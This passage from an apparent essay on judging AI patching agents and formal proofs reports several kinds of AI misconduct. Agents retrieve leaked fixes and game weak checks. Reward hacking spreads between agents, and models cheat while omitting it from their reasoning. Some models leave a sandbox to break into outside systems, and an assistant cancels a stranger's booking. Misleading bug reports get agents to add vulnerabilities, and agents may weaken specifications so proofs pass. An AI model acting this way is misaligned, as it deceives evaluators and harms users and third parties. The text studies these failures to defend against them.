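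An agent can also get the answer from the test setup. If the maintainers have already fixed the flaw and a copy of their fix is on the test machine, the agent may find and submit it. The patched server is secure, but passing the check is no evidence that the agent could repair a flaw nobody has fixed yet.

Finally, an adversary may influence the patch. Bob could report a real fault in the PDF export, but word the report so that the agent's repair also gives him a new way into the server. The repair removes the fault and passes the tests, but it leaves the server less secure.

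### The Northwestern study

In October 2026, Le and colleagues at Northwestern University published experiments on how much a patching score depends on how the test is set up. They collected 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects, 25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. Each patch had to build, stop the PoV, and pass both the old regression tests and the developer's test. They kept a bug only if its official fix passed all four checks.

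The experiment used one agent program, OpenCode, with three successive Claude models. The agent received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoV.

| Model | Stopped the PoV | Passed regression tests | Passed the developer's test | Stopped the PoV but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
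| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the PoV on nearly every task in the benchmark, but a third of the patches that stopped it failed the developer's test. The regression tests did little to distinguish good patches from bad ones, since about 95% of each model's patches passed them.

Most of these failures look like honest mistakes. The agent was not given the PoV, so it could hardly have tailored its patches to that input, and the workspace contained no project history to copy from. Some of the failing patches may even be correct, because a developer's test can require an arbitrary detail.

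With Sonnet 4.0, Le and colleagues also varied the information they gave the agent. Each arrow in this table points from the result without that information to the result with it.

| Information added | Language | Stopped the PoV | Passed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build and test | C and C++ | 72% → 92% | 28% → 36% |
| How to build and test | Go | 73% → 69% | 40% → 42% |
| How to build and test | Rust | 80% → 84% | 56% → 56% |
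| The PoV | C and C++ | 92% → 92% | 36% → 36% |
| The PoV | Go | 69% → 95% | 42% → 48% |

Build instructions help much more for C and C++ projects, which each have their own procedure, than for Go and Rust projects, which mostly share standard commands that an agent can guess. The usefulness of a PoV also depends on its form. A Go PoV is a short program that calls the vulnerable function, and an agent can read it. Most of the C and C++ PoVs are binary files that reveal little, and the bug description already included a sanitizer report.

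When the agent could see the Go PoVs, it produced 16 more patches that stopped the attack, but only 4 more that passed the developer's test. Seeing the PoVs mainly helped the agent pass the check that used them. The small differences in the table may be noise, because each condition was run only once and a single C or C++ bug changes the score by four percentage points.

The setup can also fail good work. In one series of runs, the agent program Claude Code called a second model before every shell command, but the test software had no connection to that model, so each command waited about two minutes. The delays made it look as if a weak model was struggling with a large project. Conflicts between an agent's tests and the maintainers' tests, like the one in the Fiber repair, affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run.

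### Answers left within reach

Le and colleagues also describe three runs in which Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.5, found an existing fix.

In the first run, an agent with web search worked on xz, a Go package for compressed files. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the official fix. The agent later reported that its patch took the same approach as that fix, and it cited the page.

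In the second run, the agent worked on bluemonday, a package that strips dangerous code from HTML, and the researchers left the project's full history in the workspace. According to the bug description, the flaw was a regression of an earlier issue. The agent searched the history for that issue, found the earlier fix and reproduced it almost line by line.

The third run used an old version of the test software and a bug in PHP's debugger. The agent had instructions to look in a directory for the information it needed. A configuration file there contained the location of the official patch, and the agent's edits matched that patch exactly.

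A stricter check on the finished patch would not have helped, because an official fix passes the official test. The xz and bluemonday patches both passed the PoV and the developer's test.

Le and colleagues say the agent's search of the bluemonday history was not malicious, because a human developer given the same task would have done it too. They blame the setup, which gave the agent access to the answer. This seems right, and the case is an even weaker example of cheating than they suggest. The agent found an *earlier* fix, which a maintainer would also have had on the day the regression appeared. In the PHP run, the agent followed its instructions about where to look. A company would normally be pleased if its agent discovered that someone had already fixed a flaw.

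CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test with information that the tester didn't intend it to use and that wouldn't be available in the realistic setting. The official xz fix meets both conditions if the test is meant to represent a newly discovered flaw. The earlier bluemonday fix meets only the first, because it would have been available, so a tester who wants to rule out its use has to say so.

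The defence fails when the task states the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking exercises with a defined scope and explicit rules. Every model tested went outside them at least some of the time, and AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it did so. When asked afterwards, models described these actions as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

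Leaked answers can account for most of a model's successes on a benchmark. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that the coding-tool company Cursor audited SWE-bench Pro, a set of ordinary programming tasks. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out in 63% of the tasks it solved.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only where the record showed that the agent deliberately chose to use a specific trick that affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

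The fall is hard to interpret because Luo and colleagues did not ensure that every model had the same access to project history and the internet. The newest models may have behaved better or had fewer opportunities to misbehave. Differences in which tasks the models passed explain little of the fall, since the rates were still 67% and 11% on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed.

Le and colleagues found that none of 13 benchmarks and datasets used for patching research blocked internet access at the network level. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, therefore advises buyers of repair tools to ask whether the agent could access the internet or the project's history when it earned its score.

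### Bug reports written to mislead

Repair agents often work from bug reports written by strangers. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a misleading report could make an agent fix the reported bug, pass the project's tests and add a vulnerability in the same patch. Misleading reports did so in all 12 combinations of agent and model they tried. A code-analysis tool flagged an added vulnerability in between 71% and 91% of the patches that fixed the bug. The researchers also attacked the patched programs with a small set of inputs, which worked on between 10% and 73% of the correct patches, though other inputs might have worked on more.

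The 91% comes from a model that fixed only 11% of 300 bugs, so it rests on about 33 patches. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The scenario also assumes that the project merges whatever passes its tests, or that its reviewer is careless. But the lower figures are high too, and using a second model to classify patches gave limited protection. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to sort patches into safe and vulnerable, its best accuracy was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

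The patches removed the reported bug but added a vulnerability, so they met one condition for correctness and failed another. Regression tests miss this because a patch can preserve all the old behaviour while adding something harmful.

A specification can forbid the addition by requiring that new(x) = old(x) for every request x outside D. This rules out any new behaviour that the repair does not need, provided that the owner decides what D contains. If the agent takes D from the bug report, an attacker can choose D by writing the report. The threat model should therefore count people who file bug reports among the possible attackers, and the agent should treat a report as evidence of a symptom, never as policy. Checking the rule is harder than writing it, because comparing the two versions reveals the addition only if the comparison includes an input on which they differ.

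### When a weak check becomes a reward

In training, every false pass makes the behaviour that produced it more likely. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* by scoring the same programs with two checks. The weak check used an ordinary testing tool that a program could trick into reporting success. The strict check ran the solution separately and compared its answers with the correct ones. Only the weak check affected the reward.

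One study trained four small open models on 1,461 hard problems from programming contests. When the instructions described the flaws in a weak check, the share of programs that passed that check rose during training, while the share that passed a strict check stayed near zero. Telling the models not to exploit the flaws delayed and reduced the effect but didn't prevent it. Models that had previously trained on documents about the test environment also exploited the flaws when the instructions never mentioned them.

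The difficulty of the problems probably contributed. A model that can rarely solve a problem as intended gets almost all its reward from tricks. In the earlier example, the only one of 16 patches that passed was the bad one.

Other agents then picked up the tricks without any such training, by reading programs that had passed the weak check. Suppose each agent reads k of these programs before writing its own, and a small fraction x of them are tricks. The chance that an agent reads one trick is about kx. If it copies the trick with probability θ₁, then about kxθ₁ of its attempts are tricks. If it passes honestly with probability u₀, the fraction of tricks among the next round of passing programs is about

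x′ ≈ (kθ₁ / u₀) · x

Tricks spread if kθ₁/u₀ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.04. If an agent solves half its tasks (u₀ = 0.5), the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so tricks become rarer. If it solves a tenth (u₀ = 0.1), the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so tricks double with each round while they are still rare. Hu and colleagues observed tricks spreading on hard tasks in a chain of agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro.

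The experiment made the weaknesses easy to learn about, but developers have found similar behaviour in training runs where nobody planted it. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes models that earned rewards by taking fixes from project histories or copying code left in the workspace. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that a model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The company became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly, and it traced the cause to the stored copies of the test environments.

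Wrong patches can also pass a check and end up in training data without anyone trying to game the check. Rajan examined successful runs used to train an open coding agent, and compared 873 of the patches with the official fixes by running both. 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the official fix on an input that the bug report described. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong and most of the other differences harmless. In a second training set, 5.4% of the patches were wrong. One of those wrong patches set a website's cookie for every subdomain, although the user had chosen the setting meant to prevent that.

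The damage done by a few per cent of bad examples is uncertain. Rajan makes no claim about it, but cites a controlled experiment on short Python exercises in which training with leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on unseen problems. Deliberately hackable tasks have a larger effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that were trained on such tasks, then given others whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Earlier training meant to give the models a good character did not prevent the cheating. None of these experiments trained a model on vulnerability repair, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

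### Limits on the agent's own actions

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a user who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. When the user asked it to move them up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled someone else's reservation. The booking software displayed restrictions to human visitors but did not enforce them. The assistant did what the user asked, but in a way the user had not thought to rule out. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment and broke into another company's systems to look for answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and CSIRO.

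A security goal for an agent therefore has to cover what the agent does as well as the patch it delivers. Let H be the set of computers it may contact, R the files it may read, W the files it may change and T the systems it may attack. The requirement on every trace of the agent's actions is:

G (contact(h) → h ∈ H)

G (read(f) → f ∈ R)

G (change(f) → f ∈ W)

G (attack(t) → t ∈ T)

As before, G means "at every moment". For the document server, W might contain the source code but not the tests, and T might contain only a test copy of the server, so that the agent never runs Bob's PoV against the live one.

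These are safety properties, and a monitor can enforce them by blocking each of these actions before it happens. An agent that does nothing satisfies all four, so, like "never leak", they need a second goal, in this case one for the patch.

Choosing the sets is the hard part. CAISI had given agents internet access so that they could install the packages their tasks required, and OpenAI's o3 used it to get newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar case, in which an agent checked for a more recent fix by installing a specific release of the tool it was repairing and reading the source. Any sensible H would include the package server, so the rule must also limit which versions the agent may fetch, for instance to those published before the flaw became known.

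Schneider's warning about policies that forbid sending a message also applies here, because whoever writes the rule must find every way of doing what it forbids. Le and colleagues point out that an agent without a web-search tool can still download the official fix through its shell. Luo and colleagues repaired one task by removing the answer from the project history. The original trick failed when they replayed it, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and an agent read that copy in one of seven new attempts.

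The tester's actual goal is for the patch not to depend on the hidden answer, which is a form of noninterference. In principle, the tester could run the agent in two workspaces that differ only in the hidden answer and compare the patches. But a language model's patches vary from run to run anyway, so it is much easier to remove the answer and then have fresh agents look for it, as Luo and colleagues recommend.

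Some testers state the limits only in the agent's instructions. Endor Labs, a security company, tells agents that reading the project history for fixes and searching the web for patches count as cheating. These instructions make the task clear, but the agent can still ignore them. AISI saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then take it. When a configuration error made one exercise impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, and the systems' own protections prevented any damage.

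### How well the remedies work

Tests that the agent never sees can expose a patch written to suit the visible ones. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents visible tests that exercise each feature of a program separately and withholds others that combine the features. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs in place of a working compiler. But *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests did very little to improve the detection of cheating on programming problems, while a model acting as judge detected clear cases very well.

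The difference may come from the kind of hidden test used. On the document server, a hidden test that exports a folder covers behaviour that the visible tests miss. One that exports document 19 instead of document 18 adds little unless the patch checks for specific document numbers.

Hidden tests also need checking. Rajan had a model write tests to reject known bad patches, and 61.9% of the tests also rejected the official fix. Where a trusted patch exists, discarding any test that rejects it removes these errors.

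Varied PoVs catch patches that block only one attack, as they did on PatchBench. They don't detect a copied fix, because it blocks every PoV. They are also unlikely to expose a new vulnerability introduced by a patch that followed a misleading bug report, because they target the original flaw.

Isolation deals with leaks directly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removed later project history and graded each patch in a separate environment, so that an agent's changes to its own workspace could not affect the verdict. *Maco-RL* also deleted installed copies of the target project and restored the test files before grading. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, Opus's scores dropped sharply.

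Isolation can make a task less realistic or much harder. Le and colleagues delete the entire project history, including earlier fixes that a real maintainer could consult. Deleting only what came after the vulnerable version would keep those fixes, but the bluemonday agent would still have found its answer. In another task that Luo and colleagues repaired, three models had been downloading the description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. With the network blocked, they succeeded legitimately in one of nine attempts.

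A separate reviewer can look for all three causes of a false pass, but it also makes mistakes. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, reviewing models blocked most of the tricks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the models accepted more tricks when told that the program had passed the weak check. Rajan used a model to judge whether new tests would block particular bad patches. Even after Rajan discarded every test that rejected the official fix, 16 of the 42 "yes" answers that could be checked by running the code were wrong.

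A reviewer should therefore judge the agent's work before seeing the result of the automatic check, and run the code wherever that can settle the question. The agent's own account is poor evidence, since AISI found that models often failed to mention cheating in their written reasoning or when asked. A log of the files the agent opened and the computers it contacted is much better evidence of whether it used a leaked answer. The log won't show whether a bug report misled the agent, because an agent that follows a misleading report may touch nothing outside its permitted files. To detect that, the reviewer has to compare the patch with the fault it is supposed to fix and ask, for example, why a repair to PDF fonts also changes the login code.

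## Machine-checked specifications and proofs

Fuzzing, regression tests and reruns of a PoV try a program on only some inputs, while a formal proof covers every input. Someone writes the specification in a formal language, in which each statement has exactly one meaning, and a person or a language model writes an argument that every run of the program satisfies it. A program called a proof checker then tests each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

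### How a proof covers every run

For the document server, the permission rule might be:

∀σ ∀r ∈ σ ∀d: uses(r, d) → (user(r), d) ∈ table(r)

Here σ is any trace the server can produce, r is any reply in that trace and d is any document. The predicate uses(r, d) means that r contains text from d, user(r) is the person who receives r, and table(r) is the permission table when the server sends r.

The proof is an induction, like Lamport's proof about the message buffer. When the server starts, it has sent no replies, so the rule holds. The next step is to show that no request can make it false. The code for viewing a document first checks the permission table. If it finds no entry, it sends a refusal, which contains no document text. If it finds one, that entry is what the rule requires. The code for exporting a document does no lookup, so "(user(r), d) ∈ table(r)" cannot be derived at the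 line that sends the PDF. The proof therefore fails at the same line where the server can send a document to an unauthorized user. Once a patch adds the lookup, the argument for viewing works for exporting too.

This argument does not depend on anything specific to Bob or document 17. A company with 1,000 users and 10,000 documents has 10 million pairs of user and document, and a tester would have to try each pair after every possible sequence of earlier requests.

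Proofs can also establish liveness goals, which no test can settle. To prove that every export finishes, one finds a whole number that is never negative and decreases on each pass through the loop, such as the number of pages left to convert. A proof about two copies of the server covers every pair of secrets the copies could hold.

Such proofs are long and tedious to write, which is why language models are useful here. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing them is one of the best uses for these models, because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The checker could also have a bug, but only a small part of it has to be correct. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean, a widely used language for proofs, does its checking in a small piece of code called the kernel.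 Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and different versions are unlikely to share a bug.

An error in the proof is therefore a small worry compared with an error in the specification, which the checker cannot detect.

### Specifications that prove too little

Suppose the author of the rule wants to leave out menus and error pages, and writes:

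∀σ ∀r ∈ σ ∀d: kind(r) = "document" ∧ uses(r, d) → (user(r), d) ∈ table(r)

This seemingly harmless clarification makes the rule vacuously true if the server labels its replies "view", "export" and "search". No reply ever has the kind "document", so the condition before the arrow is never true, and the rule holds even for a server that sends everything to everyone. If the author notices and changes "document" to "view", the rule is no longer vacuous, but it is too weak, because the original server satisfies it despite the export flaw.

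Assumptions can also make a proof worthless. A theorem is only as trustworthy as the axioms it depends on, which are statements assumed without proof. If the axioms are inconsistent, every statement becomes provable, including false ones. The Ethereum Foundation lists four axioms behind a set of Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. One is that a certain feature of the simulated processor is switched off.

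A theorem can also be true and useful but say little about attackers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* concerns a version of the compression library zlib that was written and proved correct in Lean. For any data d under 1 GB, the theorem says in effect that

decompress(compress(d)) = d

This constrains the decompressor only on files that its own compressor made. An attacker would send a file that no compressor would ever produce.

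Rate limits are also easy to misspecify, because "100 a minute" has more than one natural reading. The owner of the document server might specify that each user can make at most 100 exports in each clock minute, such as 10:00 to 10:01. Bob could then make 100 exports just before 10:01 and 100 more just after it, or 200 within about a second. A project listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, proves a stronger rule for web servers: any window of a given length, whenever it starts, contains at most the permitted number of requests.

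Two easy tests can catch some of these mistakes. The author can try the specification on the unpatched server, where Bob's PoV ought to violate it. Both bad versions of the permission rule fail this test, because the PoV violates neither. The author can also look for a run in which the condition before the arrow is true. If there isn't one, the rule is vacuous. But these tests expose only the mistakes for which someone has an example, and the search box would still leak under the original rule.

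### 123 libraries proved free of crashes

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the largest published project of this kind, carried out with Theorem, a program verification company. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all of which Google's OSS-Fuzz service already fuzzes.

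The specifications came from the fuzz tests, which already contain a simple goal, that the library should not crash. Claude turned that goal into a statement about all inputs:

∀x: size(x) < 64 MB → the program exits normally on x

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs of normal exit for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. A normal exit is one without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

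No fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of the possible inputs under 64 MB, because their number has more than 150 million digits. A proof for inputs under 64 MB covers all of them, but it doesn't cover a 65 MB file, and some bugs appear only at large sizes. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one bug in an image decoder took about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger. A proof limited to inputs under 1 MB would have succeeded with that bug in place.

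Where a library had a bug, Claude patched it and then wrote the proof for the patched version. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, all of which fuzzing had missed. In one, a counter could drop below zero during decompression, which could make the program write outside its buffer. Another was a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Anyone still running the old release of these libraries doesn't have the guarantee, because it applies only to the patched code.

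A proof that a patched library never crashes doesn't show that the patch is correct, because a decoder that rejects every file never crashes either. Ruling out a patch like that takes tests or a fuller specification. OpenNET reports a proof that uses a fuller specification, showing that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format.

The best-known earlier proof concerns seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. A wider count that includes abandoned models comes to about 25 person-years, with around 12 spent on the kernel itself and most of the rest on tools and reusable libraries.

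Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as the seL4 proof. That ratio overstates the difference in achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a full description of its behaviour requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing, and machine-written proofs may be longer than they need to be. The more important change is that 123 existing libraries now have proofs, when a single small kernel had taken a team of specialists years.

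In *lf-lean*, published by the company Theorem, models translated 1,276 statements from a logic textbook into Lean and proved each translation faithful. The models handled 97% of the statements unaided and finished the rest after people spent about two person-days solving six very hard ones. By the company's own estimate, people alone would have needed about 2.75 person-years for the same task. However, textbook material is tidier than most software.

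### What the proofs assume

A proof is about a mathematical model of a program, so its guarantee applies to the real program only as far as the model matches it. If the model describes source code, the guarantee also depends on the compiler being correct, because a faulty compiler can turn correct C into vulnerable machine code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this dependence by proving properties of the machine code itself.

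However, they did so for RISC-V processors, and most servers and laptops have x86 or Arm chips. The compiler produces different machine code for those, so someone who runs one of the 123 libraries on an x86 server is trusting the compiler again. Other teams are working on x86 and Arm. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a whole x86 program running as a Linux process. Google DeepMind verified an Arm version of libsignal, the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

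The program also depends on other software. The zlib post reports that fuzzing the verified library revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The theorem about zlib was still true, but it assumed that the runtime was correct.

Sometimes the formal model and the running code are separate, and people have to compare them. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces cryptographic evidence of which language model wrote a given reply. It exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not guarantee that all three agree, so someone has to review the Lean statements by hand.

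A proof also depends on assumptions about the environment. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time, in a model of Linux. A web server that uses the same library in many threads at once could fail in ways the model leaves out. Processor models normally assume that memory keeps whatever the program wrote there, which excludes Dullien's attacker who flips a bit. The document server's permission rule relies on a similar assumption in user(r), which names the account that made the request. If Bob has stolen Alice's password, he can read document 17 and the rule still holds.

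All these assumptions belong in the threat model, and a proof is useful partly because it forces people to write them down. A test run also depends on the hardware and operating system, but testers rarely list their assumptions.

### Why permissions are harder to specify than memory errors

Writing the 239 no-crash specifications required no advice from the libraries' owners. The rules about memory come from the programming language and the processor, and they are the same for an image decoder as for an XML parser. No owner wants a program to read past the end of a buffer, so one definition works for thousands of programs, and a machine can apply it without information about their purpose.

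Somebody who knows the company has to supply the permission rule, and the rule can change whenever the company reorganises. The predicate uses(r, d) also takes more work than it appears to, because somebody has to decide whether it covers titles and the search box's match counts, and then find every path by which a document can reach a user.

Some security goals lie between these two cases. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI*, a newsletter, describes a tool that needs no formal specification from its user. It finds each call to a potentially dangerous function, such as one that opens a file, and generates a condition that the model must prove before the call. In a case study, this ruled out path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. The same approach could require a permission lookup before every call that reads a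 document, but somebody would still have to specify which functions read documents and what permission is sufficient.

### Who writes the specification

A standards body wrote the specification for RFC 1950 long ago. The developers who wrote the fuzz tests also wrote most of the specification for the no-crash proofs, without intending to. Theorem's translation project took its specification from the source code, since each translated statement had to mean the same as the original. That method scales well because it needs no extra human effort, and it suits patches that should not change behaviour. But any specification derived from code preserves the code's mistakes.

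For libsignal, Google DeepMind's team defined the scope and prepared instructions for Gemini agents, and then the team and the agents drafted the specifications together. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to connect the machine code to a model of the processor, and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. This is a sensible use of limited human attention if the agents flag the right 1%, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may not notice that the relevant code needs review.

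In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions because proofs have become easier to produce. In their example, an engineer at Anthropic had an AI model formalise a piece of the company's software, mostly in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real. But when one model writes the description of the code, the specification and the proof, the result shows only that the three are consistent with each other, and the code may still be incorrect.

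The owner may not have much to review. For the document server, the owner would have to read and approve a few lines and the definitions behind them, which is far less work than reviewing the whole program. An agent could help by turning the rule into examples, such as "Bob searches for a word that appears only in Alice's document", and asking the owner what should happen in each.

### Can language models infer what the owner meant?

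Many recent benchmarks of verified programming give the model a finished specification and score the code and the proof it produces, so they don't measure whether a model can write the right specification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* calls for more benchmarks of both specification writing and proofs.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model Claude Mythos 5 on a benchmark of 21 logic bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program is supposed to follow, often one that nobody has written down. In "blind" trials the model had to infer the rule from the source code, while in "informed" trials the researchers supplied it.

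| Method | Bugs found, rule inferred | Bugs found, rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The model found nearly all of the bugs when it was given the rule that each bug broke, but missed about half or more without it. Some of this difference has nothing to do with writing specifications, because supplying the broken rule also hinted at where to look. A complete list of rules from an owner gives a weaker hint.

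Newer models do better without the rule. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of this improvement comes from memory. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten made public by the end of 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so the improvement is real but smaller than it appears from the full counts.

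The researchers counted a bug as found if the model supplied an input on which the patched and unpatched programs gave different results. They assumed that a model which could do so had inferred the correct rule, and never compared its rule with the true one. This is a reasonable way to grade bug finding, but it would be too lenient for grading a specification, since one good example is compatible with many wrong rules.

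A direct test would compare the model's specification with a trusted one, ideally by proving that each implies the other. Where there is no trusted specification, evaluators can collect runs that the owner has labelled good or bad and count how many the specification classifies correctly. For example, it should reject a run in which Bob gets Alice's PDF but accept one in which Alice gets it. Without good runs in the test, a rule that forbids every export would score well. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* proposes a related method for finding bugs, in which a model has to write down its assumptions about a program and a fuzzer then searches for inputs that violate them. If the fuzzer finds one, either the program or the assumption is wrong, and someone who knows the program's purpose has to decide which.

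The proof covers every run of the program, but people judge the specification by reading it and trying examples, so they test it on only a sample of cases.

### Proving instead of patching

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that works on formal verification, argues that defenders should prove that critical components, such as access control and memory isolation, behave as intended. Galois points out that Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use such models too, and they need only one bug that defenders have missed.

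This holds only for the kinds of vulnerability that the specification rules out. A document server with a perfect proof of memory safety would still need a patch for its export path. Metz argues more broadly in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application.

A specification can exclude an attack without anticipating it, which partly answers this objection. Suppose a service adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that every output be a positive number. An attacker who could run their own code inside the service could make it output 0. A proof that the service never outputs 0 therefore shows that no input lets an attacker run code there, even though the specification doesn't mention injected code. The same reasoning applies to the no-crash proofs. Code injected through an input file could crash the program,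 so a proof that no input under 64 MB crashes it also shows that an attacker can't take it over with a file that small.

The argument holds only if the model is detailed enough to represent an attacker overwriting the program's code. A model of machine code can be that detailed, but a simplified model of the source may not be. The argument also depends on the attacker gaining enough control to produce a forbidden result. Bob doesn't need that control, because the server answers his ordinary request.

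Size is another reason not to rely on proofs alone. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets, and even those as resource-intensive. Browsers and operating systems are far larger. Engineers can partly get around this by verifying a small component that confines the others. seL4, for example, isolates the parts of a system so that a flaw in one can spread only through channels the designers allowed. Galois hopes that AI will cut the work from person-years to person-days, but acknowledges in *High Voltage*, its project to verify critical infrastructure, that it has yet to show this works at scale.

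Finally, proofs need maintenance. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes code for moving data securely between buffers that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the proof failed in the latest version of the proving tool, which searches for proofs differently. Repairing it by hand would have taken several days, so he gave the job to an AI agent.

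Agents may well make this kind of upkeep easy, but the easiest way for an agent to make a failing proof pass is often to weaken the specification. If someone adds a new export format to the document server and forgets the lookup, the proof of the permission rule will fail. An agent could add the lookup, or it could weaken the rule by adding the condition kind(r) = "view". The checker would accept either change. The owner should therefore let the agent edit the code and the proof, but not the specification or its axioms.

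## What a short horizon leaves out

A repair involves three lengths of time that are easy to confuse. The working time is how long the agent spends on the task, say 30 minutes for the document server. The run length is how long each observed run of the program lasts, which may be two seconds for a test that requests document 17 as a PDF. The outcome delay is how long it takes to find out whether the patch worked, which may be months.

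The time an agent spends working on a patch and the length of the program runs it checks can vary independently. Suppose a patch leaves a database connection open each time the server refuses a request, and the server has 500 connections. An agent could work for a week and miss the problem if every test restarts the server after one request. Another agent could find it in ten minutes by sending 501 forbidden requests to one running copy. A proof can cover runs of any length, however quickly the agent writes it. But neither tests nor proofs can show whether someone will undo the patch next year.

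### The case for ending early

Quick verdicts have practical advantages. A 15-minute check lets an agent revise its patch four times an hour, while a 90-day check allows about four revisions a year. If a patch breaks exports, the company can restore the old code within minutes, although this also restores the flaw. But it can't take back a document that Bob has already downloaded.

Another argument is that AI systems are less dangerous if their objectives end soon. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, the researcher davidad (David Dalrymple) proposes building a shutdown timer into powerful AI systems instead of a shutdown button. A system with an open-ended goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could no longer pursue the goal. It also has a reason to acquire money, computers or influence, which help with almost any goal. A system whose objective ends soon has a reason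 to acquire them only if they help before then. For example, an agent with 30 minutes to repair the export path gains nothing from a hidden account that becomes useful next month. Short objectives also give people a regular opportunity to change course.

But this argument covers only the agent's incentives, and the patch keeps running after the agent stops. An agent scored only on those 30 minutes has no reason to plant a trap for next month, but it also has no reason to prevent a failure then.

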